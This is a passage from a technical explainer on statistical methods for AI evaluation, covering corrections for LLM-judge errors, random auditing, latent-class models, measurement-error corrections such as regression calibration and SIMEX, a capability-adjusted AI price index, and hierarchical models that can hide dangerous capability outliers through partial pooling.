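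The same study used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. It tested two judges on three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and treated a random 10% of the votes as labelled. Over 1,000 random splits, the tuned, maximum-likelihood and related efficient methods gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, with coverage near 90%. Plain prediction-powered intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true value but were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the possible range. Intervals from raw marks never contained the true value in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair.

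The judges contributed little to the narrower intervals, because J was between 0.14 and 0.46. By the variance formula above, even the best judge could narrow a human-only interval by only about a tenth. Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the Rogan–Gladen correction. Even with unlimited judged runs and a true rate of 50%, a judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.85 each before the correction beats using the same human labels for a plain average. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for beating the plain average, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions.

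Lee and colleagues computed Rogan–Gladen intervals on their own Chatbot Arena data, with six target models and a tenth of the votes as labels. The intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, with coverage of 95% to 99%. These widths are not directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues because the data, judges and confidence levels differ.

Rogan–Gladen is more accurate when the labels come from runs with a different success rate. Suppose the 200 labelled runs came from an older system that truly succeeds 60% of the time. The judge passes 61% of its runs, so the average human-minus-judge difference is only −1 point. Adding that to the new system's 35.5% gives 34.5%, which is still too high, while Rogan–Gladen gives 30%. Lee and colleagues held the test accuracy at 50% in simulation, varied the calibration accuracy from 25% to 75%, and likewise found that Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased while prediction-powered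 inference did not. Tuned prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice if evaluators can label a random sample of each system's runs. Rogan–Gladen suits labels from elsewhere if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places.

### When error rates differ between systems

That condition often fails. If a new system writes more persuasive wrong answers, the judge's specificity may fall from 0.90 to 0.80 on its runs. A true success rate of 30% then appears as 42.5%, and the old correction reduces it only to 38.2%. In general, the bias is

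[ μ(Se′ − Se) + (1 − μ)(Sp − Sp′) ] / J,

where Se′ and Sp′ are the judge's true rates on the new system and the other symbols refer to the calibration set. A large calibration set makes the interval narrower without removing this bias. In the example, the new system would overtake an older one with a true rate of 35%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and the study checked its marks against the answer key. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points ahead by the answer key but 12.7 points behind by the judge's raw marks. J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models with the error rates from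 Qwen's answers widened Gemma's false deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3.

Calibrating Rogan–Gladen separately for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. Tuned prediction-powered inference with labels for both models correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true value. Using another model's labels in prediction-powered inference doesn't avoid the problem either, because Fiedler shows that the formula then reduces to Rogan–Gladen.

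Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems, with intervals, before using one calibration set for all of them. These checks can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

A judge's accuracy on agent runs may depend as much on the length of the run as on which system produced it. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of expert-marked web-browsing runs, in which the sensitivity of three judges was between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of runs and between 0.18 and 0.48 on the longest third. The analysis doesn't show that length itself caused the drop, but an agent that takes more steps to succeed would lose marks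 either way. Asking the judge repeatedly and taking the majority can lower sensitivity further. If sensitivity is 0.18, a majority of three independent calls has a sensitivity of about 0.09.

One remedy is to estimate the grader's error rates separately for each kind of run, but this requires human labels for both successes and failures of every kind. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 kinds, defined by length, task family and tool use, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures for each. With 600 labels, only 21% of the runs under evaluation belonged to a kind that met this requirement, and even with 4,800 labels, only 80% did.

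Random auditing needs far fewer human marks. Evaluators send each run to a human marker with a known probability, which may be higher where the judge is less reliable. They predict every run's mark from the judge's verdict and the run's features. For each audited run, they then add a correction to the prediction, equal to the human mark minus the predicted mark, divided by the run's audit probability. If that probability is 0.1, the difference is multiplied by ten because the run also represents nine unaudited runs. The average across all runs is an unbiased estimate of the average human mark, even if the predictions are poor, because the evaluators control the random selection.

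Ameur and colleagues compared the approaches on a partly synthetic benchmark with four agents. A single shared Rogan–Gladen correction was off by up to 24.5 points, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Two versions of random auditing kept the bias below 0.3 points, and their intervals contained the true value 93.9% and 95.0% of the time. Auditors should decide how many labels to collect before starting, or use intervals that account for repeated checking. When the team recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after each of up to 3,000 runs, the intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of simulations.

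### Estimating grader effects by regression

A regression can estimate differences between graders and differences between systems at the same time. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out the UK AI Security Institute's version, which uses Bayesian generalised linear models. For pass-or-fail marks, a simple model of this type is

log-odds of a pass = baseline + grader effect + system effect + grader–system interaction.

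The log-odds are log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of a pass. The grader effect measures how lenient a grader is overall, and the interaction measures whether it is especially lenient towards a particular system, such as one from its own model family. Analysts can add terms for response length, question difficulty and whether a grader is unusually harsh on a particular question. With several graders, the model assumes that each one's leniency comes from a distribution for its type, human or automated. This partial pooling makes the estimates more stable for graders that marked only a few responses.

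The paper works through an invented researcher's project with scores from 1 to 10. In one step, a person and an automated judge each mark 50 questions answered by two systems, and a single fit estimates both the judge's severity and the gap between the systems. A later step simulates new scores from the fitted model with and without the overall grader effects. Agreement rises sharply without them, so most of the disagreement came from consistent severity rather than erratic marking. All the data are simulated, so the examples demonstrate the method but not how real judges behave. *LLM judges on trial*, a short summary by the UK AI Security Institute, explains that Bayesian methods were chosen to express uncertainty when data are noisy or limited.

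An interaction in such a model can appear even when the judge favours no system. The judge in the first example has the same sensitivity (0.95) and specificity (0.90) for every system, but on the log-odds scale it raises the weaker system's score by 0.25 (from 30% to 35.5%) and the stronger one's by only 0.04 (from 60% to 61%). In a regression with only grader and system terms, this difference would appear as an interaction. Analysts who have human marks for the same runs can check for favouritism by estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each system.

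### When human labels are wrong

Regression can show that human graders and automated judges differ, but it can't show which are right unless one group serves as the standard. Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference both treat human grades as correct. They therefore estimate the rate at which people would pass the runs, which can differ from the true pass rate if people make mistakes.

Suppose human markers' sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95. If a system truly succeeds on 30% of its runs, the markers would pass 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 32% of them. With labels from a random sample of those runs, either method converges on 32%, and more labels only narrow the interval around that figure. If the judge misgrades the same runs as the human markers, their agreement also makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

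Having several people mark each run reduces careless mistakes. VerifyBench, a benchmark for testing judges, uses at least two markers per answer and a third to settle disagreements. Adding markers doesn't help if people reasonably disagree about what counts as success. Lee and colleagues suggest that evaluators may then have to estimate a distribution of human judgements.

### Latent-class models without trusted labels

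If there are no trusted labels, analysts can infer the true outcome of a run from several judges' grades. A latent-class model assumes that each run belongs to one of two hidden classes, success or failure, and estimates the success rate together with each judge's error rates. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene introduced the approach in 1979.

Two judges are not enough. Their marks can agree or differ in four ways, which gives three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns: the success rate and two error rates for each judge. Three judges give seven frequencies and seven unknowns. The usual solution also assumes that each judge is better than chance (J above 0) and that, given the true outcome, the judges' errors are independent. The covariance between the marks of judges 1 and 2 is then μ(1 − μ)J₁J₂, with similar expressions for the other pairs. The third central moment, T, which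 is the average product of all three judges' deviations from their mean marks, is μ(1 − μ)(1 − 2μ)J₁J₂J₃. Dividing its square by the product of the three covariances cancels every J:

T² / (C₁₂ × C₁₃ × C₂₃) = (1 − 2μ)² / [μ(1 − μ)].

This narrows μ to two possible values, such as 0.3 and 0.7, and the sign of T determines which is correct. Without the assumption that J is positive, the data would fit equally well with the labels "success" and "failure" swapped.

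Repeated marks from the same automated grader can be far from independent, which limits how much combining them helps. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 marks from seven open-weight models. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, marks from the same judge on the same answer had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten marks gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent marks.

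A latent-class model that ignored the correlation between repeated marks of the same answer counted ten identical mistakes as ten independent confirmations. Its 95% interval for the rate of false passes missed the value from human labels in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and answer set. Replacing the binomial distribution with a beta-binomial one, which allows for correlated marks, raised coverage to 90% on the balanced set. The extra parameter requires more marks per answer. Three are enough if the correlation is known. Otherwise, four can leave two solutions that fit equally well, and five are enough in almost every case. If repeated marks are always identical, adding more of them doesn't help.

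Different models used as judges can still make correlated errors, because they often share training data and designs. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that these errors may be correlated in any way, in which case the judges' marks only place bounds on the success rate. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) instead models the dependence between judges, which requires an assumption about its form.

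In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, three judges shared a source of error. Assuming the judges' errors were independent gave an estimated success rate of 50.2%, when the true rate was 52.5%. Allowing for the actual amount of dependence gave a range from 41.3% to 59.7%. The amount of dependence can't be estimated from the judges' marks alone, so it has to come from another source, such as human labels. In further simulations, the average error of the label-free method rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the dependence grew, while a random human audit of 10% of runs kept the average error below 1 point.

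## How does evaluation noise differ from well-characterised measurement error?

Evaluators can correct for a grader's mistakes only if they have outside information about how often it is wrong. A calibrated laboratory instrument comes with that information, and many standard methods for handling measurement error assume the analyst has it. Evaluation scores violate those methods' assumptions in several ways, some of which are harmless while others require a different model.

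### Errors of known size

Suppose a laboratory weighs a sample on a balance. A calibration service has compared the balance with standard weights, and its certificate puts a standard deviation of 0.03 g on any remaining constant offset. The laboratory also knows from hundreds of past weighings that single readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.08 g, however heavy the sample is. The average of four readings therefore has a random error of 0.08/√4 = 0.04 g. The offset and the scatter are independent, so their variances add, and the combined standard error is

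√(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 g.

If the errors are normal, the 95% interval extends about 0.10 g either side of the average.

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) sets out the general rules for such calculations in its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (GUM, 2023). The GUM divides uncertainties into those an analyst estimates from repeated observations, such as the scatter, and those based on other information, such as the certificate. The analyst then combines the two kinds using a formula that links the result to its inputs. JCGM describes measurement as involving comparison with a standard, and the GUM's basic method is meant mainly for well-characterised physical quantities.

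Meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies, uses a similar model. Each study reports an estimate y with a standard error s, which the analyst treats as known, and the studies' true effects vary around a mean μ with variance τ²:

y = true effect + error, where the error is normal with variance s².

The best guess at one study's true effect is then

μ + λ(y − μ), where λ = τ² / (τ² + s²).

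With τ² = 1 and s² = 0.25, λ is 0.8, so an estimate 2 units above the mean moves back to 1.6 units above it. This shrinkage is called partial pooling, and λ is the reliability of the estimates. The standard error from a trial with hundreds of patients is usually precise enough that treating it as known does little harm. An analyst could apply the same model to benchmark scores, with systems in place of studies.

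### Where evaluation scores depart from this model

The most basic difference is that AI evaluation has no equivalent of the standard weights used to calibrate scales, so evaluators can't measure a benchmark's offset by testing it on a system of known capability. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the field as having "little in the way of metrology" and producing results that are largely incomparable. A normal error model with mean zero can't reveal an offset either, but it still gives sound comparisons between systems if the offset is the same for all of them.

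The size of the noise also depends on the success rate. On 100 unrelated tasks with one run each, the standard error is 5 points for a system that succeeds half the time, 3 points at 90% and 1.4 points at 98%. A known-variance model can give each system its own standard error, but evaluators have to calculate that standard error from the observed score, so an error in the score also affects the standard error.

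For example, suppose a system with a true success rate of 90% passes 19 tasks in one set of 20 and 17 in another. Meta-analysis weights each result by one over its estimated variance, which gives the sets weights of 421 and 157. The luckier result gets more weight because its estimated variance is smaller, and the combined score is 92.3%. A plain average gives the correct 90%. With hundreds of tasks in each set, this bias would be small.

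Another difference is that evaluators often have only a few runs from which to estimate the noise. For normally distributed readings, the GUM allows for this by using a t-distribution, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.57 when the variance comes from six readings. That doesn't work for pass-or-fail runs. A system with a 90% chance of success on a task passes all six runs 53% of the time, and the estimated variance is then zero, so the interval has no width whatever the multiplier.

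The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the results, doesn't help, because resampling a set of passes produces only passes. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small benchmarks, both bootstrap intervals and the usual intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true rate too rarely.

A known-variance normal model fails when the estimated variance is falsely zero, as it is after six passes out of six, but a binomial likelihood still works. The likelihood is p⁶, which equals 0.53 at p = 0.9 and 0.12 at p = 0.7, so the data favour the higher value without ruling out the lower one.

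Systems tested on the same tasks also share part of their error. Suppose ten systems each have a standard error of 4 points, and half of each system's error variance comes from a choice of tasks that raises or lowers all ten scores together. The standard error of their average is 3.0 points, but assuming independence would give 1.3. In a paired comparison of two systems, the shared part cancels, so assuming independence overstates the error. A normal model can account for shared error if the analyst supplies the covariances as well as the variances. JCGM warns against leaving out such dependencies without justification.

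A published standard error may also leave out part of the noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites as examples MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, and PaperBench, in which agents reproduce research papers. Both report standard errors for repeated runs on fixed tasks, and the paper advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty. If an analyst enters these errors as s in the meta-analysis model, the missing noise that differs between systems inflates τ². The fit then exaggerates the real differences between systems and pulls noisy scores too little towards the mean.

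### Classical and Berkson error

The effect of an error on later analysis depends on its form as well as its size. Keogh, Shaw and colleagues (2020), in *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables*, set out the standard theory for epidemiologists, who often have to work with noisy measurements of diet or exposure. The main distinction is between two forms:

classical: recorded value = true value + error, with the error independent of the true value;

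Berkson: true value = recorded value + error, with the error independent of the recorded value.

Single blood-pressure readings have roughly classical error, because they scatter around the person's usual level. Berkson error arises when everyone in a group receives the same value. *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression* gives the example of job exposure matrices, which assign workers a hazard exposure based on their job. If the assigned value is the correct average for the job, workers' true exposures scatter around it.

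Classical and Berkson error can both occur in one evaluation. A system's score on a sample of tasks scatters around its capability, so the error is roughly classical. If evaluators rate every task in a category at the category's average human time, the tasks' true difficulties scatter around that rating, which is Berkson error. Recorded values are more spread out than the true ones under classical error and less spread out under Berkson error.

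Some errors fit neither form. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) argues that errors in the measurements researchers obtain from AI systems are unlikely to be classical, partly because the outputs are often categories. For instance, when runs are marked as successes or failures, an error can only lower the mark of a successful run or raise that of a failed one, so the error depends on the true value.

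### Why noise in a predictor flattens a slope

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much time AI systems save a software team. Each extra unit of capability saves 10 hours a month, and true capability has a variance of 1 across the systems studied. The analyst has only scores with classical error, whose variance is 0.25. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of predictor and outcome divided by the variance of the predictor. The error is unrelated to the hours saved, so the covariance stays at 10 × 1 = 10. But the variance of the scores is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the estimated slope is

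10 / 1.25 = 8.

Statisticians call this attenuation. In general, the slope shrinks by the factor

true variance / (true variance + error variance),

which is the reliability λ again. Testing more systems doesn't remove the bias, and only produces a narrower interval around 8.

Berkson error of the same size would leave this slope unbiased. If true capability has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25, the recorded values have a variance of 0.75. Their covariance with the outcome is 10 × 0.75 = 7.5, so the slope is 7.5/0.75 = 10. The error adds scatter around the line, which widens the interval. But with an S-shaped curve, Berkson error also flattens the slope. If the log-odds of success fall by 1 for each unit of difficulty, and true difficulty scatters around its recorded value with a standard deviation of 1, the fitted log-odds fall by only about 0.86 per unit.

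Classical noise in the outcome is less harmful than noise in the predictor. Suppose an analyst plots the scores of 25 systems against their release dates. The dates have a variance of 1 (in years squared), and the true scores scatter around a straight trend with a variance of 0.25, so the standard error of the slope is √(0.25/25) = 0.10. Measurement noise with a variance of 0.75 raises it to √(1/25) = 0.20. This doubles the width of the slope's confidence interval but does not systematically shift its centre, as long as the noise is unrelated to release date. A trend in capability over time is therefore easier to estimate than the effect of capability on something else. Human task times are a predictor in METR's curve, so classical noise in them flattens the curve.

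Noise in one predictor can also bias the slopes of others. For example, newer systems tend to be more capable, so if a regression uses both release date and a noisy measure of capability, the estimated effect of release date includes part of the effect of capability.

### Three ways to correct the slope

An analyst can't detect attenuation from one score per system. The variance of the scores, the variance of the outcomes and the covariance between them aren't enough to determine four unknowns: the variance of true capability, the error variance, the slope and the scatter around the line. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* explains that any correction needs information beyond the main data, such as repeated measurements of the same subjects.

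Regression calibration, the most common correction, replaces each recorded value with the expected true value. In the example, the analyst subtracts the error variance, 0.25, from the variance of the scores, 1.25, to get the variance of true capability. Dividing that by 1.25 gives λ = 0.8. The analyst then moves every score a fifth of the way towards the mean, which lowers the variance of the scores to 0.8² × 1.25 = 0.8 and their covariance with the hours saved to 8. Refitting the line gives a slope of 8/0.8 = 10. Dividing the original slope by 0.8 gives the same result.

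This works because the calibrated values have Berkson error, which does not bias the slope of a linear regression. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) stresses that the remaining error must be uncorrelated with the other predictors, so analysts normally include those predictors when they calculate the expected true values. The original error must also carry no information about the outcome once true capability is known. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* adds that the relationship between the noisy measure and the reference measure must be linear with constant scatter, which may require taking logarithms first.

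Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) corrects a regression slope for measurement error by adding more error and tracking how the slope changes. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The analyst adds random noise to the recorded values, typically with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original error variance. At each level, the analyst refits the regression to 100 noisy copies of the data and averages the slopes. The analyst then fits a curve to these averages and extends it to estimate the slope at a total error variance of zero.

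In the example, the slope is 8 with no added noise and falls to about 7.3, 6.7, 6.2 and 5.7 at the four levels of added noise. A quadratic curve fitted to these points reaches 9.7 at zero error, while a straight line reaches only 9.0. SIMEX's accuracy therefore depends on the shape of the extrapolation curve. If the error variance were 1 instead of 0.25, the uncorrected slope would be 5 and the quadratic correction would give only 7.5.

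Nab and Groenwold found the same weakness in simulations that used correct information about the error variance for both methods. Across the scenarios, the median bias was 0.8% for regression calibration and −19% for SIMEX. The median coverage of the 95% intervals was 95% for regression calibration and 85% for SIMEX. SIMEX is still useful for complicated models, because the analyst only has to simulate the error and refit the model.

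The same paper applies both methods to blood pressure and creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in pregnant women. With one reading per woman, a rise of 10 mmHg in systolic pressure was associated with a rise of 1.18 μmol/L in creatinine (95% interval 0.14 to 2.23). Based on four readings per woman, a single reading had a reliability of about 0.6. Both corrections raised the estimate and widened its interval, to 2.04 (0.22 to 4.23) with regression calibration and 1.67 (0.15 to 3.29) with SIMEX.

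A latent-variable model instead treats true capability as unknown and fits the measurements and the outcome together:

score = capability + error;

outcome = a + b × capability + scatter.

With two scores per system, the model can estimate the error variance from the data. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the covariance between the scores equals the variance of true capability, which is 1 in the example. Each score has a covariance of 10 with the outcome, so the slope b is 10/1 = 10.

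The model can also replace normally distributed scores with pass counts and a binomial likelihood. This removes the need for a separate standard error and correctly handles a result of six passes out of six. But the analyst has to specify how capability varies across systems and how it affects the outcome. Because the outcome data help to estimate capability, a mistake in modelling the outcome can distort the capability estimates.

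All three methods go wrong if the estimated error variance is too small. Repeated runs on the same tasks underestimate it because they can't show whether a system is unusually good or bad at those particular tasks. If systems had the variances calculated for GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench, and their chances of success correlated at 0.9 across tasks, three runs on each of 100 tasks would reveal about two thirds of the error variance that differs between systems. Correcting for only that share in the software-team example would raise the slope from 8 to 9.2 instead of 10. Scores from two different sets of tasks would also capture the missing part.

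### Estimated capability in an AI price index

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared several treatments of this problem on real data. The study estimates how fast the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen. Following the price of each existing model misses much of the fall, because new models are often better than old ones but cost about the same. Zhu therefore fitted a regression, repeated over successive 13-month windows, to the prices that companies post for using their models:

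log price = constant + β × capability + month effect + error.

The month effects show how the price changed at constant capability. The data include 21,024 posted prices and capability estimates for 782 models, based on 4,605 benchmark scores. Zhu estimated capability with an item response model for the log-odds of each score. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so Zhu moved the 89 scores at those limits inward by 0.1 percentage points. Halving this adjustment barely changed the index.

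The standard errors of the capability estimates range from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135. One treatment ignores them and uses each point estimate as if it were exact. Another is regression calibration, with the formula

calibrated capability = μ + λ(estimate − μ), where λ = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here s is the standard error of the model's estimated capability, μ is the average estimate for models that first appeared in the price data in the same month, and τ² is the variance of true capability around μ. Zhu estimated τ² as 0.275 by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates around μ. A model with the median standard error has a λ of 0.94, so its estimate hardly changes. A model with a standard error of 1 has a λ of 0.22, so its calibrated value is close to the average for its month.

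The remaining treatment, which Zhu chose in advance, uses plausible values. It draws 20 possible capabilities for each model from the range that its benchmark scores allow, runs the analysis on each set of draws and combines the results. From January 2025 to July 2026, the three treatments gave these results:

| Treatment of capability | Price gradient, β | Annual fall in log price | 95% interval |
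|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.11 to 0.89 |
| Regression calibration | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.43 to 1.07 |
| Point estimates | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.59 to 1.19 |

The gradient is the increase in log price per standard deviation of capability, and the table gives the median across windows. A fall of 0.51 in log price is about 40% a year, and a fall of 0.89 is about 59%. Tracking the prices of existing models gives a fall of only 0.07, or 7%.

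The gradient matters because the measured fall in price comes entirely from the models' growing capability, which the index values at the gradient. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. With plausible values, the growth in capability is worth 0.58 a year, so the measured fall is 0.58 − 0.07 = 0.51. With point estimates, it is worth 0.96, so the measured fall is 0.89.

Plausible values give the smallest gradient because each draw adds noise unrelated to price. This resembles the simulation step of SIMEX without the extrapolation. In the software-team example, adding noise with a variance of 0.25 to the scores would lower the slope from 8 to 6.7. Zhu acknowledges that draws made without using the outcome, here price, bias the gradient towards zero.

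Regression calibration avoids that bias if the error in capability is classical and unrelated to price once true capability is known. Zhu does not claim to know which treatment is correct, and the results give some reason to doubt these assumptions. Classical error should make the uncorrected gradient too small, so calibration should have raised it above 1.00, but the gradient fell to 0.82. This may be because the least precise estimates tend to belong to older models, whose prices may relate differently to capability. Errors in the estimated standard errors could also contribute. The interval for this treatment is probably too narrow, because it accounts for the sampling of prices but not for uncertainty in the calibration.

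The choice of benchmarks mattered at least as much as the treatment of random error. Zhu's capability scale relies on ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones, and six of them showed signs that models might have trained on the test questions. Refitting the scale without those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998) but changed the distances between them. The annual fall dropped to 0.34 with plausible values, 0.35 with regression calibration and 0.38 with point estimates. None of the three corrections for random noise can show which set of distances is right.

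The paper's first version reported an annual fall of 0.73, using plausible values and data up to August 2026. The August prices came from live web pages, while all earlier prices came from archived copies. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero, so Zhu concluded that the index's fall in August reflected the change of source. The revised version uses data only up to July, which lowers the estimate to 0.51. It also withdraws a result about the price per completed task, because every interval for that price now includes zero.

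## How does a hierarchical model fit all the stages at once?

Zhu estimated capability from benchmark scores first and then put the estimates into a price regression. A hierarchical model can instead describe every stage of an evaluation, from human timings to graders' marks, and estimate all the unknowns together, using random effects for systems and tasks.

### One model for the whole chain

A generative model is a recipe for simulating data from quantities that nobody observes. Suppose several people attempt each task against the clock, each system makes several runs, and a grader marks the runs. The recipe could then be as follows, where ~ means "is drawn from":

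| Quantity | Distribution |
|---|---|
| Ability of system i | aᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ₁²) |
| Typical human time for task j (logarithm) | hⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ₂²) |
| Each recorded human time (logarithm) | Normal(hⱼ, σ₃²) |
| Difficulty of task j | dⱼ ~ Normal(α + βhⱼ, σ₄²) |
| System i's chance of success on task j | pᵢⱼ ~ Beta with mean logistic(aᵢ − dⱼ) and concentration κ |
| True outcome of a run | success with probability pᵢⱼ |
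| Grader's mark | pass with probability Se after a success and 1 − Sp after a failure |

The scatter σ₄ allows a task to be easier or harder for AI systems than its human time suggests. If σ₄ were zero, human time would determine difficulty, as METR's curve assumes. The beta distribution allows for overdispersion. The last line contains the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The analyst chooses priors for the remaining unknowns: μ, α, β, κ, Se, Sp and the four spreads.

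To fit the model, the analyst multiplies the probabilities on all these lines, for every system, task, timing and run, and multiplies the result by the priors. The true outcome of a run is usually unknown, so the analyst calculates the chance of a pass mark as in the Rogan–Gladen correction, with pᵢⱼ in place of the overall success rate. If a person has checked the run, their verdict can replace this calculation. Software then draws thousands of combinations of the unknowns in proportion to their posterior probability, a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). For each draw, the analyst can calculate any quantity, such as a system's success rate on four-hour tasks, and the spread of the results includes the uncertainty from every stage.

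Because all the lines share one product, data from any stage can change the estimates for any other. Take a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. If the rest of the data suggest that a system has a 60% chance of success on a task, a pass mark is right with probability

0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10) ≈ 0.93.

If the rest of the data suggest a 5% chance, the same mark has only a 33% chance of being right. The human timings help determine the task's difficulty, so they affect how likely an automated grader's mark is to be right.

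Marks also change the difficulty estimates. A run with a chance of success p provides information p(1 − p) about difficulty, on a scale where a normal prior with variance 1 provides 1. Suppose σ₄ is 1, the abilities and typical human times are well known, and p(1 − p) averages 0.15. Six independent runs by one system then provide 0.9, so they get 47% of the weight in the difficulty estimate, and the human time gets the rest. With ten systems, the runs get 90%. Overdispersion with κ = 2 lowers these shares to roughly 25% and 77%. A task's human time therefore matters less for estimating its difficulty as more systems attempt it. Human times are still needed to estimate the line α + βh, which converts abilities into task lengths.

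Analysts can add terms to any line of the model. Hardy and colleagues' model for nine agent benchmarks gives the log-odds of success as a constant plus ten effects, which include benchmarks, tasks, models, scaffolds and several of their interactions. *GIM* (2026) fits ability, difficulty and discrimination together with an offset for each of five judges. Across 53 model configurations, abilities estimated from a single judge's scores, after subtracting that judge's offset, had a correlation of at least 0.998 with the jointly estimated abilities. This shows that the judges agreed once their differences in leniency were removed, but an error common to all five would remain.

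The grader line can also allow for mistakes by human labellers. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) gives each item a probability of being positive, drawn from a beta distribution that depends on how many people labelled it positive or negative. One positive label gives an average probability of 0.75, and three give 0.875. The human labels therefore inform the estimates of the judges' sensitivity and specificity without being treated as certain.

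### How partial pooling works

The partial pooling in the meta-analysis model follows from multiplying a prior by a likelihood. Suppose an analyst estimates a system's ability separately in several domains, such as coding and web research. Let x be the true deviation of one domain from the system's average, in log-odds. The data give an observed deviation y with standard error s, and the true deviations vary between domains with standard deviation τ. The posterior for x is proportional to

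exp(−x²/2τ²) × exp(−(y − x)²/2s²).

It is highest where the two exponents balance, which is where x/τ² = (y − x)/s². Solving for x gives

x = λy, where λ = τ² / (τ² + s²).

This is the same λ as before, the between-group variance divided by the sum of the between-group and sampling variances. If τ is 0.5 and s is 1, λ is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the model shrinks an observed deviation of 1.0 to 0.2. A true deviation of 1.0 would be two between-group standard deviations from the mean, while a sampling error of that size is only one standard error, so most of the observed deviation is probably sampling error. The posterior standard deviation is √(τ²s²/(τ² + s²)) ≈ 0.45. With four times as much data, s would fall to 0.5, and the model would shrink the same observed deviation only to 0.5.

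Partial pooling makes the estimates much more accurate on average. With the same values of τ and s, the mean squared error is 1.0 if the analyst reports each domain's raw result, 0.25 if the analyst gives every domain the system's average, and 0.20 with partial pooling. It helps most when the domains are similar and each has little data. With thousands of questions per domain, λ is close to 1 and pooling changes almost nothing.

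### How pooling can hide a dangerous outlier

Pooling can increase the error in some domains even when it lowers the average error. For a domain with true deviation x, the expected squared error of the pooled estimate is 0.04 + 0.64x². This exceeds the raw estimate's error of 1.0 when x is above 1.22 or below −1.22. If true deviations are normally distributed, only 1.4% of domains fall in that range, but they may be the ones a safety evaluation is meant to find.

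Suppose a system succeeds at 10% of tasks in a typical domain and 45% in a hazardous one, a difference of 2.0 in log-odds. Pooling shrinks this difference to 0.4, which corresponds to a 14% success rate in the hazardous domain. If extra safeguards are required above 25%, the probability that the system is over the threshold is 6% under the pooled posterior, but 82% using only the hazardous domain's results and a flat prior.

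The 6% figure is correct if the hazardous domain varies as the others do, but badly wrong if, for example, the developer trained the system heavily on that domain. In that case, the analyst can leave the domain out of the pooling or include the amount of relevant training as a predictor. Reporting the unpooled result beside the pooled one at least lets readers see the disagreement.

Another option is to replace the normal distribution of true deviations with a Student t-distribution, which makes extreme values more likely. With three degrees of freedom, the same scale of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.3, the most probable true deviation after an observed deviation of 2.0 is 1.84, compared with 1.47 under the normal distribution. With a standard error of 1, the t-distribution gives 0.36, slightly less than the normal distribution's 0.40. A different distribution therefore can't make up for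 missing data, and cutting the standard error from 1 to 0.3 would take about 11 times as many independent runs.

The grader example carries a similar risk. If a system is the first to solve a very hard task, the hierarchical model may attribute the pass mostly to a grading error. People should check surprising passes, since one human review can be enough to tell whether the success was real.

### What the data can identify

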